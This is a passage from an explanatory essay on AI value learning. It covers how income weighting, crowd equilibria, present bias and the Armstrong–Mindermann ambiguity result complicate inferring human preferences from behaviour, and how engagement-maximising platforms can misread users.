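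Changes in political influence would provide a further check, especially if their causes were unrelated to public opinion. Suppose farm policy in every state implies a weight of 1.5 on farmers, and a court then caps political donations in some states but not in others. The weight falls to 1.2 in the states with the cap and stays at 1.5 elsewhere, while surveys show no change in what people want. Donations had presumably been raising the farmers' weight by about 25%. If the surveys imply a weight of 1.0, something else, such as the number of farmers in marginal constituencies, accounts for the remaining difference between 1.0 and 1.2, or 20%.

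The evidence would be weaker if a legislature had passed the cap itself, because a change in public mood might have produced both the cap and the new farm policy. Even a well-measured gap between surveys and policy may not be a distortion, because officials often know things the public doesn't. Researchers could test for this by giving a random half of the respondents the evidence officials had. If the informed half's answers moved most of the way towards the policy, the gap was mainly a difference in knowledge. If their answers didn't move, unequal influence would be a more likely explanation.

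## Do markets and crowds reveal what a population wants as a whole?

Markets and crowds are imperfect evidence of what a population wants as a whole. A learner that distrusts laws because lobbyists help to shape them could look at what people buy instead, but a rich person can pay more than a poor one for something they want equally. People's behaviour also depends on what everyone else is doing, so a crowd can reach an outcome that none of its members would have chosen.

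### How spending weights people by income

Suppose a doctor has one appointment left today. A woman who earns $200,000 a year would pay up to $100 for it, and a man who earns $20,000 would pay up to $30. A learner that measures value by willingness to pay will conclude that the woman should get the appointment.

Economists often assume that utility rises with the logarithm of income, so a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone. An extra dollar is then worth 1/y units of utility to someone with income y. The woman's $100 is worth 100/200,000, or 0.0005 units, to her. The man's $30 is worth 30/20,000, or 0.0015 units, to him. Under this assumption, he would gain three times as much from the appointment as she would.

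In general, someone with income y will pay about y × Δu dollars for something that raises their utility by Δu. Adding up willingness to pay across a population therefore gives

total willingness to pay = y₁Δu₁ + y₂Δu₂ + …

This adds up people's utilities, weighting each person's by their income, so the woman's utility counts ten times as much as the man's.

The figure of ten depends on the logarithm and on the assumption that a dollar matters equally to any two people with the same income. The man might be a student whose parents pay his rent, so that $30 matters less to him than his income suggests. Across millions of people such exceptions should roughly cancel out, and few economists doubt that a dollar usually matters more to the poor.

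The same weighting affects consumer surplus, which is the difference between the maximum people would pay for something and what they actually pay. The Sloan Foundation, which funded research on this problem, gives the example of a $20 book for which three buyers would each have paid up to $40, making the total surplus $60. If one of the three is poor, his $20 of surplus probably represents more well-being than the others', but the calculation counts all three equally. Economists often use this measure to advise on policy, especially in antitrust cases.

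Averages in dollars can also hide who bears a loss. In the 1980s Japan limited its car exports to the United States, and an earlier study put the average cost to car buyers at $317 per household. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey got almost the same average, $319, for households likely to buy a car, but the median household lost nothing, to the nearest dollar. They expect gaps like this to be common when wealthy buyers are relatively insensitive to price. A learner that relied on the average would overestimate how much most households minded the policy.

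### Negishi weights

Climate economists met this problem when they built models of the whole world economy. Many of these models compute the emissions policy that maximises global welfare. If a model counts everyone's utility equally, its solution also moves income from rich regions to poor ones until they are equal, even though its users had asked only about emissions. Modellers can prevent this with Negishi weights, which multiply each region's utility by the inverse of the utility an extra dollar adds there. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar adds 1/y in a region with income y, so the region's weight is y. The dollar then counts as y × 1/y = 1 everywhere, and moving money between regions never increases the model's measure of welfare. In effect, the model treats the existing distribution of income as optimal.

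The economist Elizabeth Stanton criticised this practice in an article that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016) quotes and discusses. She calls the weighting a key ethical assumption that hardly any of the models' users know about. In her view, the resulting advice would be optimal only in a world where global redistribution cannot and will not happen.

The comment from Equitable Growth replies that this concedes too much, because a good policy counts everyone's utility equally even if nobody is going to redistribute income.

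Suppose two regions have equal populations, but income is $60,000 a head in one and $3,000 in the other. The rich region could cut its emissions at a cost of $100 a head, which would spare the poor region $20 of damage a head. In a model with Negishi weights, the cut is a net loss of $80, so the optimal policy excludes it. With equal weights, the optimal policy includes it, because the poor region's gain as a share of income (20/3,000) is four times the rich region's loss (100/60,000).

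The comment seems right. If the rich region won't send money, cutting emissions may be the only way it will help the poor region, which strengthens the case for equal weights. The Negishi verdict makes more sense if the rich region does send money, because it could then keep emitting and pay the poor region $50 a head, leaving both better off than the cut would.

Negishi's original result, from 1960, matters more directly for value learning. He showed that, under standard economic assumptions, a competitive market reaches the same allocation as a central planner who maximises a sum of utilities with these weights. Suppose a learner observes a market economy, models the society as one rational agent, and infers whose welfare that agent cares about. With logarithmic utility, it will find that the agent cares about people in proportion to their incomes, so the inferred weights reflect who owns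 what, even if the model fits the data very well.

### What milk purchases imply

Economists can estimate such weights from ordinary shopping. Matthew Backus and Jett Pettus used US retail milk purchases from 2018 to estimate the welfare weights that an adviser implicitly uses when recommending whatever maximises total surplus in dollars. They presented the paper, "Surplus and Distribution", at the American Economic Association session *Market Power and Inequality* (2025). Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey report that the 2024 version found higher weights for people with higher incomes.

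Milk purchases can carry this information because households respond differently to prices. In a common model of demand, which uses the noisy-choice formula, a $1 price rise divides the odds that a household buys a carton by exp(m), where m is what a dollar is worth to that household. If the odds fall to a third for a poor household and to two-thirds for a rich one, m is about 1.10 for the poor household and 0.41 for the rich one. Economists convert utility into dollars by dividing by m, so total surplus counts the rich household's utility about 2.7 times as heavily as the poor household's.

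As with β in inverse reinforcement learning, purchases determine m only relative to how noisily each household chooses. If poor shoppers simply compare prices more carefully, their purchases will look the same as if each dollar were worth more to them. To attribute the difference to the value of money, an economist has to assume that rich and poor households choose equally noisily, or fix the scale in some other way.

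Income also affects the prices people pay for the same goods. Kunal Sangani told the same American Economic Association session that high-income households pay retail markups 15 percentage points higher than low-income households, and that half of the gap arises within the same store. In his model, this is because people who earn more per hour have less reason to spend time hunting for bargains. A learner that took a higher price as a sign of stronger desire would mistake less bargain-hunting for stronger desire. Sangani also found that a household of any given income pays higher markups when it shops in a richer area, so its spending depends partly on its neighbours' incomes.

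### Weights that fall with income

The usual remedy is to multiply each person's willingness to pay by a weight that falls as income rises:

w = (y/ȳ)^(−σ)

Here ȳ is a reference income, such as the national median. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1%. Setting σ to 1 gives logarithmic utility. The table applies several elasticities to the doctor's appointment.

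| Elasticity σ | Weight of the man's dollar relative to the woman's | His $30 counts as | Who gets the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $30 | The woman |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | $95 | The woman |
| 1 | 10 | $300 | The man |
| 1.4 | 25 | $754 | The man |
| 2 | 100 | $3,000 | The man |

The verdict changes at an elasticity of about 0.52. Most published estimates are around 1 or higher, so the man's claim looks fairly secure, but its size varies widely across them. Economists estimate the elasticity from how people insure themselves, how they save, or how satisfied they say they are at different incomes. Each method needs strong assumptions. For instance, insurance choices show how one person trades money in bad times against money in good times. Using them to compare two people requires Harsanyi's assumption that both would react in much the same way.

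*Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) distinguishes "utility-weights", which correct the bias in willingness to pay, from weights that express a concern for equity. A value learner should also keep them separate. It needs utility-weights to convert dollars into well-being before it can infer whose well-being a society cares about. A concern for equity is part of what it is trying to learn, like the exponent p that Pardeshi and colleagues inferred from officials' decisions. If a designer combines both into a single number, nobody will be able to tell which part came from the population.

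In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analysis, to allow them to weight benefits and costs by income, with a suggested elasticity of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version, which has no such weights. An agency could therefore have counted the man's dollar 25 times as heavily as the woman's in 2024, and would have gone back to counting them equally in 2025.

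Income weights can also overcorrect. US agencies normally apply one value of a statistical life to everyone, although poorer people would pay less to avoid the same risk. If the woman would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and the man would pay $30, an agency that uses the $65 average for both has already more than doubled the man's measured benefit. Multiplying his $65 by an income weight would correct for his poverty twice. An AI that learns from official analyses would have to account for the corrections they already contain.

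### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Many economists would leave willingness to pay unadjusted and let the tax system deal with inequality. *Law, Taxes, Inequality, and Surplus* (Guttentag, 2022) describes a presumption that taxes redistribute better than legal rules. The usual reasoning is that a rule that favours the poor discourages earning, as a tax does, and also distorts whatever the rule governs. Giving the man the appointment, for example, wastes $70 of surplus. If the woman bought it for $65 and he got the money, each would be $35 better off than if he had used the appointment and she had kept her money.

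But somebody has to give him the money, and because taxes discourage work, giving a poor person an extra dollar costs richer people more than a dollar. Hendren (2014), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, concludes that surplus to the poor should count about 1.5 to 2 times as much as surplus to the rich. The man's $30 would then count as $45 to $60, which still isn't enough to win him the appointment. Hendren's weights can easily differ from utility-weights because they measure the cost of helping him through taxes, not how much the help is worth to him.

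Guttentag argues for an exception when a legal rule only divides a surplus. If a seller would accept $10 for something a buyer values at $50, they can trade at any price in between. A rule that moves the price from $40 to $20 favours the buyer without stopping the sale. Guttentag sees no reason in advance to prefer taxes to such rules, and argues that such surpluses are everywhere.

Whatever its merits for policy, the tax argument gives little support to a learner that treats prices as values. The argument assumes that some officials maximise surplus while others redistribute income according to a view about fairness. A learner that has seen only prices has no such view. It would count a tax that costs the woman $1.20 and gives the man $1 as a loss of 20 cents, so it would oppose every redistributive tax that costs more than it gives, including those the argument relies on.

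The division of labour may be good enough for an AI system that compares bridge designs in a country with a working welfare state. It works much less well for a system that learns humanity's values, because no world government taxes rich countries to compensate poor ones.

Willingness to pay doesn't give the learner a fixed standard of efficiency, either. Lozada (2020) points out that the set of efficient outcomes generally shifts when the distribution of income does. Suppose a bar owner values late-night music at $200. A poor neighbour could pay at most $50 for silence, but if she had a legal right to it, she wouldn't sell that right for less than $500. The music continues if the bar has the right to play it and stops if she has the right to silence. Each outcome is efficient given who started with the right, even though both people's preferences are the same in the two cases.

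### When a crowd doesn't choose like one person

Even with better weights, a learner would still have a problem if it treated total spending as the choices of a single agent. No stable preference could explain why the shopper bought four loaves and one pint of milk when bread cost $2 and milk $1, then one loaf and four pints when the prices swapped. But two people with stable preferences could together produce the same totals.

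Suppose a baker buys only bread and a dairy farmer buys only milk. In the first week the baker has $8 and the farmer has $1, so they buy four loaves and one pint. In the second week the baker has $1 and the farmer has $8, so they buy one loaf and four pints. The loop in their joint purchases comes entirely from the change in who had the money.

In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how general this problem is. They studied excess demand, which is how much more of each good people want to buy than to sell at given prices. If all consumers are rational in the textbook sense, their total excess demand must meet three conditions. It changes without jumps as prices change, it stays the same if every price doubles, and the total value of what people want to buy equals that of what they want to sell.

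Some collection of rational consumers could produce almost any pattern that meets those conditions, at least while no price is close to zero. Rational people can, as a group, want more of something as its price rises, or appear to change their preferences from week to week. A learner that saw only the totals could wrongly conclude that the people are irrational, or fit a preference that none of them has.

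Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that economists can test the assumption of rationality against totals and prices if they also know each person's income. In the example, a learner that knew who had the $8 each week could easily explain the purchases.

William Gorman showed in 1953 that a crowd behaves like one consumer, however income is divided among its members, only if everybody spends an extra dollar in the same way. If the baker and the farmer each spent 50 cents of every extra dollar on bread and 50 cents on milk, moving money between them wouldn't change what they bought in total. Real people don't meet this condition, since poor families spend more of an extra dollar on food than rich families do.

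Even where Gorman's condition holds, the imaginary consumer is no guide to fairness. Total purchases would stay the same if the baker took most of the farmer's money, so they can't show whether anyone objects to this.

A crowd can also behave like one consumer if each person's share of total income never changes and nobody changes how they divide their budget as they get richer. The baker and the farmer meet the condition on budgets. If the baker always has 90% of their joint income, together they buy exactly what one person would buy if she spent 90% of her money on bread and the rest on milk. A learner would infer that this community cares nine times as much about bread as about milk, but the ratio comes from the baker being nine times as rich as the farmer.

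### Drivers on two roads

Crowds can mislead a learner even when no money is involved. In a standard example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, everyone in a town drives to work by one of two roads. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if they all do.

As long as anyone is on the long road, the short road is faster, so drivers keep switching until they are all on the short road and the trip takes an hour. Nobody can then save time by going back. The average time, in hours, is

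T(x) = x × x + (1 − x) × 1

The average travel time is lowest when x is 0.5, where it equals 0.75 hours. Half the drivers would take 30 minutes and the rest would still take an hour. Nobody would lose, and if drivers took turns everyone would gain. But their behaviour will never show that they would welcome this arrangement, because anyone on the long road can save time by leaving it.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, selfish drivers take at most a third longer on average than they would under the best arrangement. The two-road town reaches this limit, since an hour is a third longer than 45 minutes. The proof limits how much time is wasted, but a learner can still draw badly wrong conclusions from the drivers' behaviour.

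Suppose a learner can measure travel times on both roads and wants to know how much drivers mind an hour in traffic compared with an hour on the open road. This ratio, k, is in fact 1, because drivers mind the two equally. The council then improves the long road so that it takes 48 minutes, or 0.8 hours. Drivers now spread out until both roads take the same time, which happens when 80% use the short road.

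A learner that treats the town as one agent assumes that this split minimises the town's total discomfort, kx² + 0.8(1 − x). This is lowest when x = 0.4/k. Since x is 0.8, the learner infers that k is 0.5, so that drivers mind traffic half as much as they really do. It would also advise the council against a toll, because it assumes that the current split is already the best one for the town. A learner that models individual drivers assumes instead that drivers on the two roads have equal discomfort, so k × 0.8 = 0.8, and it correctly infers that k is 1.

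The error grows if congestion builds up more sharply. If the short road takes x⁴ hours, the learner that treats the town as one agent will estimate k as 0.2, however much data it collects.

### Learning from the crowd or from its members

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, found an error of this kind in an existing method for learning rewards from large populations. A mean field game models a population of identical agents, so large that no single agent can affect the "mean field", which is the share of the population in each situation. Each agent responds only to the mean field. The population is at an equilibrium if everyone follows the same strategy and that strategy is the best response to the mean field it produces. The population is at a social optimum if no other common strategy would give a higher average reward.

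Earlier researchers simplified the problem by replacing the population with one central controller, whose reward is the population's average, and applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to it. Chen and colleagues call this population-level IRL. It searches for a reward under which the observed behaviour is the best the whole population could do. Self-interested agents often do worse as a group than they could, so the method tends to infer a reward that differs from their actual one, as when the learner in the town arrived at a k of 0.5.

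Their alternative is individual-level IRL. Let J(μ, π) be the total reward that an agent can expect from strategy π when the mean field is μ. The two methods look for a reward that meets different conditions:

Population-level: J(μ, π) ≥ J(μ′, π′) for every strategy π′ and the mean field μ′ that results if everyone follows it

Individual-level: J(μ, π) ≥ J(μ, π′) for every strategy π′

Under the individual-level condition, we check whether one agent could do better by changing strategy while everyone else's strategy stays the same. A real driver faces this choice, since nobody can move all the town's drivers to another road.

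Chen and colleagues tested both methods on simulated populations of 100 agents whose rewards they already knew. In three models, self-interested agents invested in product quality, dealt with spreading malware or played rock-paper-scissors. The individual-level method learned rewards that led to almost the same behaviour as the true ones in these models, while the population-level method did worse. Both methods did well in two models with cooperative agents, but the individual-level method needed less data because it learns from each agent's record separately, while the population-level method gets only one example from the whole population.

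The researchers then changed how actions led to outcomes and checked whether the learned rewards still produced sensible behaviour. This test matters more for a system that will have to act in new conditions. The population-level method again made much larger errors with self-interested agents. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) later adopted the individual-level form in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*.

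Even a learner that models people as individuals may not find a single answer. A reward of zero for everything makes every strategy a best response, so it fits any behaviour. Chen and colleagues accept that several rewards may explain the same data, and their theorem shows only that, with enough data, the true reward is among the solutions. In the original town, where everyone used the short road, an individual-level learner could conclude only that k was at most 1. A population-level learner would have concluded that k was at most 0.5, which excludes the true value. The individual-level learner could find the exact value only after the long road was improved, so a learner needs to see how people respond when the crowd around them changes.

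Situations like this are common. A parent may buy her son a smartphone only because everyone else in his class has one. A population-level learner would infer that parents want classes full of smartphones. An individual-level learner could infer that she mainly wants her son not to be left out, if its data included some classes where few children had phones.

A test for consistent choice wouldn't catch the population-level error, because some crowds behave exactly like one rational agent. Çelikok and colleagues describe a theorem that a single agent with a certain kind of objective behaves exactly like a crowd of self-interested agents in a matching mean field game. If the long road takes L hours, drivers in the two-road town settle wherever x²/2 + L(1 − x) is lowest. Their behaviour will fit this formula however often the council changes L, so the town will look like an agent with a stable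 goal. But none of the drivers has that goal, and the formula includes only half of the x² hours they spend in total on the short road.

### Whether a unique equilibrium is safe

The two-road town is a counterexample to Chen and colleagues' remark that if a game has only one equilibrium, it is also the social optimum. When the long road takes an hour, the only equilibrium has everyone on the short road, because any other split gives someone a reason to switch. The average trip takes an hour at this equilibrium and 45 minutes at the optimum. Population-level IRL is therefore not guaranteed to be safe when the equilibrium is unique.

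The town meets their definition of a mean field game. Every driver starts at home, picks a road, and loses an amount of time that depends on the share of drivers on that road. The remark seems to come from their description of a social optimum as the best of the equilibria. If that were right, a game with only one equilibrium would have its optimum there. But the town's optimum is an even split between the roads, which isn't an equilibrium because anyone on the long road could save half an hour by switching.

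This slip doesn't affect the individual-level method, which doesn't rely on it, but it makes population-level IRL less safe than the paper suggests. Before using population-level IRL, a designer would need evidence that the equilibrium and the optimum coincide, as they can when people share a goal; proof that the equilibrium is unique isn't enough.

### When drivers have different incomes

If all drivers are identical, a designer who has learned one driver's reward can work out the average for any traffic pattern. When incomes differ, purchasing power again affects the outcome. Suppose the long road takes an hour, half the town would pay $40 to save an hour, and the other half, who earn a quarter as much, would pay $10. The council puts a $10 toll on the short road. With half the drivers on each road, the short road saves 30 minutes, which is worth $20 to the richer drivers and $5 to the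 poorer ones. All the richer drivers therefore pay the toll and all the poorer ones take the long road, which gives the town its shortest average travel time.

A learner that modelled each driver correctly would still find that the richer drivers will pay four times as much to save time. If it measured value in dollars, it would infer that saving their time matters four times as much. But with logarithmic utility, half an hour is worth the same to both groups.

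The council could instead hold a daily lottery for places on the short road, which would achieve the same average time. It could also keep the toll and share the money equally, which would give every driver $5 a trip and leave both groups better off than in the original jam. The drivers' choices of road can't show which of these they would think fairest, because none of them had to choose between a toll and a lottery.

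## Can a learner tell weakness of will from preference?

A learner can observe that a person chooses one thing in advance and another in the moment, but behaviour alone doesn't reveal which choice is the mistake. The learner needs an assumption from outside the data to tell weakness of will from preference.

Suppose a woman counts everything that happens after today at half its value. Tonight she can stay up to watch three more episodes of a series. She values the pleasure at 10 and the tiredness she would feel tomorrow at −15. She halves the tiredness to −7.5, so staying up looks 2.5 better than going to bed, and she stays up. If she had decided a day earlier, both the pleasure and the tiredness would have been in the future. She would have halved them to 5 and −7.5 and chosen to go to bed. Economists call this pattern present bias.

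A learner that assumes she is rational and sees only what she does tonight will infer that the pleasure outweighs the drawbacks. If it controls her television, it will therefore queue a fourth episode.

A learner that also sees the refusal can at least rule out ordinary impatience. Someone who halves the value of everything with each day of delay would value the bargain a day ahead at 5 − 3.75, or 1.25, and would accept it both times. But the two choices also fit a woman who has no present bias and is bad at imagining fun. Perhaps the episodes are worth 20 to her, but a day ahead she can picture only half of that. She then refuses in advance, when she compares 10 with 15, and accepts tonight, when she compares 20 with 15. A helpful system would switch the television off for the present-biased woman but leave it on for this one.

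The noisy-choice formula doesn't settle this either. It treats both choices as noisy evidence about one fixed value, so if the record contains equal numbers of each, the learner concludes that she is indifferent. If nine observations in ten come from late evenings, it concludes that she likes the bargain and that her refusals are slips. Most digital records consist mainly of choices made in the moment, so a learner using them will tend to reach the second conclusion.

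### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem arises much more generally. They suppose that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation is useless. The learner has to split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns rewards into actions. Their first theorem is that every reward function fits, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

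For the woman with the television, the candidates include these.

| Planner | Reward | What a helpful AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Halves everything that comes later | Episodes 10, tiredness −15 | Help her go to bed |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Leave her alone |
| Perfectly anti-rational, always picking the worst action | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stop her doing anything she chooses |
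| Pure habit, indifferent to rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing matters |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour. This ambiguity is worse than the familiar ones in inverse reinforcement learning. Not knowing the scale of the rewards is harmless, because doubling them all changes no ranking, and a learner can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a rational person in more environments. More environments don't help here, because the rational and anti-rational explanations make the same predictions in all of them.

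An AI's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have achieved under the person's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier result that whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. If the AI makes no assumptions about planners, every reward function fits the person's behaviour, so it can't rule out regret that large.

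### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy by measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Any program that describes a person's planner and reward already contains everything needed to predict her, because running the planner on the reward gives her behaviour. A few extra lines turn it into the fully rational explanation, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the program predicts and then picking the action with the highest reward. Absurd explanations like this one are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation.

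The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to state how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than for wine, and a full account of those people would have to include that difference. People also disagree, both across cultures and within them, about what counts as irrational, so someone has to choose among their judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with examples but don't prove it.

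The anti-rational explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. It can be built from the sensible explanation by reversing the planner, so that it seeks what it used to avoid, and reversing the reward too. Together the two changes leave behaviour the same and add only a couple of minus signs to the program. Favouring short programs therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a language designed for the purpose the right answer could be written as a single character.

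Critics have suggested other measures of simplicity. A learner could count running time as well as length, since the absurd explanations might take longer to run. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the habit explanation runs as fast as the behaviour itself, and that a small change makes the others nearly as fast. A learner could also require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude a simple planner with a complicated reward. But it could meet this requirement by using the habit explanation in half of all situations and the fully rational one in the rest, which is no more sensible.

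A more practical reply is that people understand one another's wants and weaknesses quite well, so the task can't be impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people manage it, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. That seems right, and it makes the theorem less alarming. Almost everybody would accept that people aren't systematically trying to get what they hate, and that assumption alone rules out the anti-rational explanation. The mild disagreements are harder to settle, because we have no equally obvious assumption for deciding whether the woman's view at bedtime or her view the day before should count.

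### The assumptions a learner needs

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives several examples. Some are so obvious that nobody would think to write them down, such as that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others settle conflicts within a person, for instance by ranking moral values above tastes, or cover how to extend someone's preferences to new situations. Gorman and Armstrong think writing out the full list by hand would take far too much work, so programmers would have to try some assumptions, see what the system does, and revise them.

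Examining how someone makes a decision may provide some of the information about their preferences that their behaviour doesn't. In a poker hand that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Alice has a full house and must call or fold. Judging by the cards, she will almost certainly win, but her opponent Bob is playing as if he has a better hand. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and trusts the odds, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and trusts his confidence. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. If we could see that her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, we would know that she wants the money.

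Even then, we would have to know that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" in her procedure represents the chance of winning. Nothing in a human brain is labelled. We could also do what most people would do and watch Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards, but interpreting those hands requires assumptions too.

The usual normative assumption about weakness of will is that a choice made calmly and in advance represents the person better than one made in front of the temptation. This is a reasonable default for decisions about staying up late, but a bad rule for someone who plans to work every weekend and then goes to the park when his children ask, because the later choice may represent him better.

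### Learning from biased people

A person's bias can help a learner infer what they want, provided the designer has made the right assumption about that bias. *Human irrationality* tested this with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check what the learner infers. The researchers started from the standard equation for planning ahead and altered one part at a time. Some simulated people chose somewhat randomly. Some overestimated their luck or their control over events, some felt losses more strongly than gains, and some judged an experience mainly by its best moment. Three kinds were short-sighted in different ways.

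In the first tests, the simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. The learner was given the type and degree of each person's bias, observed up to 30 steps, and calculated the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions. Extreme biases usually made the reward harder to infer. But for every type of bias except the one about losses and gains, at least one degree of bias let the learner infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person.

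The late-night bargain shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner knows that being tired tomorrow has a value of −15 to the woman and that the episodes are worth between 5 and 14. A rational woman would always go to bed, so watching her would teach the learner nothing about how much she likes the series. A woman who gives tomorrow's tiredness half its weight stays up if the episodes are worth more than 7.5 and otherwise goes to bed, so the learner can infer something from her choice about how much she likes it.

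The same thing happened in a simulated driving task. A driver who planned far enough ahead merged between two cars however much he cared about speed. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed swerved off the road to overtake. There were four possible rewards, so a guess would be right 25% of the time. The learner typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50% after observing drivers who planned three steps ahead. This fell to about 25% for drivers who planned seven steps ahead, so it had learned almost nothing from them.

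The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the learner assumed the noisy-choice formula and the person had some other bias, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In the late-night example, a learner that assumes rationality infers from the woman staying up that the episodes are worth at least 15, or the closest value it treats as possible, when they may be worth only 8.

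An approximately correct model is often good enough. If the learner models her as counting tomorrow at 60% instead of 50%, it puts the threshold at 9, which is much closer to the correct 7.5 than 15 is. In many of the simulations, learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree still beat one that used the noisy-choice formula, as did learners that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

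The 2024 proofs about learners with a wrong model of people support the same conclusion. They guarantee some tolerance for errors about how noisy people's choices are, but none for errors about how people discount the future. A learner that overlooks present bias makes the second kind of error.

It is less clear that a learner can discover the right type of bias for itself. *Human irrationality* notes that an earlier attempt to learn people's biases from data did only slightly better than the noisy-choice formula, which the researchers blamed on their neural network. The simulated people also had only one bias each, whereas real people have several at once, including some that psychologists have yet to describe.

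### Using a bias against someone

A system that models people's weaknesses well enough to correct for them can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000. Each video had five features that could match what the user enjoys and five others, such as cliffhangers, that could match the user's irrationalities. The user was most likely to finish a video if both sets matched. But only the first set gave the user any value, and a poor match on that set was worse for them than doing something else.

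A recommender that had complete information about the user and was designed to get videos watched succeeded about 77% of the time, and left the user worse off by about 2.4 units a day. One that picked the video the user would most enjoy succeeded about 46% of the time and left the user better off by about 3 units. Recommenders that started with less information moved towards the first result as they learned.

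Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly instead of learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour. Their simulation doesn't quite support that. The harmful recommender had full knowledge of the user's preferences, and it did harm because its goal was to get videos watched. Gorman and Armstrong also stipulate that cliffhangers are worth nothing, which people who enjoy cliffhangers would dispute. The simulation does give designers a good reason to make sure a system has the right goal before it has a detailed model of people's weaknesses, because a system with only the model could do a lot of damage.

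### Why more people don't fix a shared bias

Averaging the choices of millions of people won't remove the effect of weakness of will. Random slips cancel out, but present bias doesn't, because nearly everyone who has it errs in the same direction.

Suppose each person in a population faces the late-night bargain. Its true value is −5 for the average person, but their behaviour makes it look like +2.5, as the woman's did, which is a shared error of 7.5. The reading from each person's behaviour also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 50. A learner that assumes people are rational averages the readings. The table shows the typical result.

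| People observed | Learner's 95% range for the average value | Learner's confidence that staying up is worth it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −7.3 to 12.3 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 to 3.5 | More than 99.999% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 to 2.6 | Practically certain |

The learner's estimate is just as wrong with a million people as with 100, but its range includes the truth with 100 people and shrinks to almost nothing around the wrong answer with a million. If a cautious designer had told the system to act only when confident, that rule would have prevented the mistake in the small sample and allowed it in the large one.

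Weaker links between people's errors matter too. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice, averaging over a million people is about as accurate as averaging over 100 people whose errors are independent. The correlation could come from something everyone shares, such as the same feed design on every phone.

Large datasets do help in another way, because they contain variety. Some people order tomorrow's lunch today, and others order when they are hungry. Some set their phones to lock at eleven. A learner can compare such groups to estimate how strongly people favour the present, far more precisely with a million people than with a hundred. But it must still assume that the advance choice is the one to respect. If that assumption is wrong for most people, a precise estimate of the bias will make every correction wrong in the same direction.

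### A model of users who stay too long

Online platforms already learn from behaviour at this scale. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping that the host will take it away. Refilling the bowl would be fine if it had held salad.

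In their model, a user watches items one after another. An item is worth v on average while the user still wants to be there, and W is what the user could have gained from doing something else in that time. After each item there is a probability q that the user still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the user's impulsive side, in which case they watch the next one whether they want to or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. A user who visits the platform can expect

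items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time when the user wants to be on the platform, and the second covers the time when they can't stop. The user's reflective side knows this in advance and stays off the platform if the net value is negative.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish.

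| Moreishness p | Items watched per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that judges its content by how long people watch will see steady improvement as p rises to 0.8, where the user gets nothing from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness changes. If p rises slightly above 0.8, the user leaves for good, which would baffle the platform's operators if they thought their most engaged users were their happiest.

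If p is 0 and better content raises q to 0.8, the user also watches five items, but gets a net value of 10 instead of 1. Session length can't distinguish the two cases. The platform in the model tries to help its users, but harms them because it misreads their behaviour.

Engagement can mislead a platform even if nobody is weak-willed. A series of twelve instructional videos may hold someone for longer than one good video that answers their question. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly best for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. So whether behaviour is good evidence depends on how moreish the platform's content is, which the platform can't tell from viewing times.

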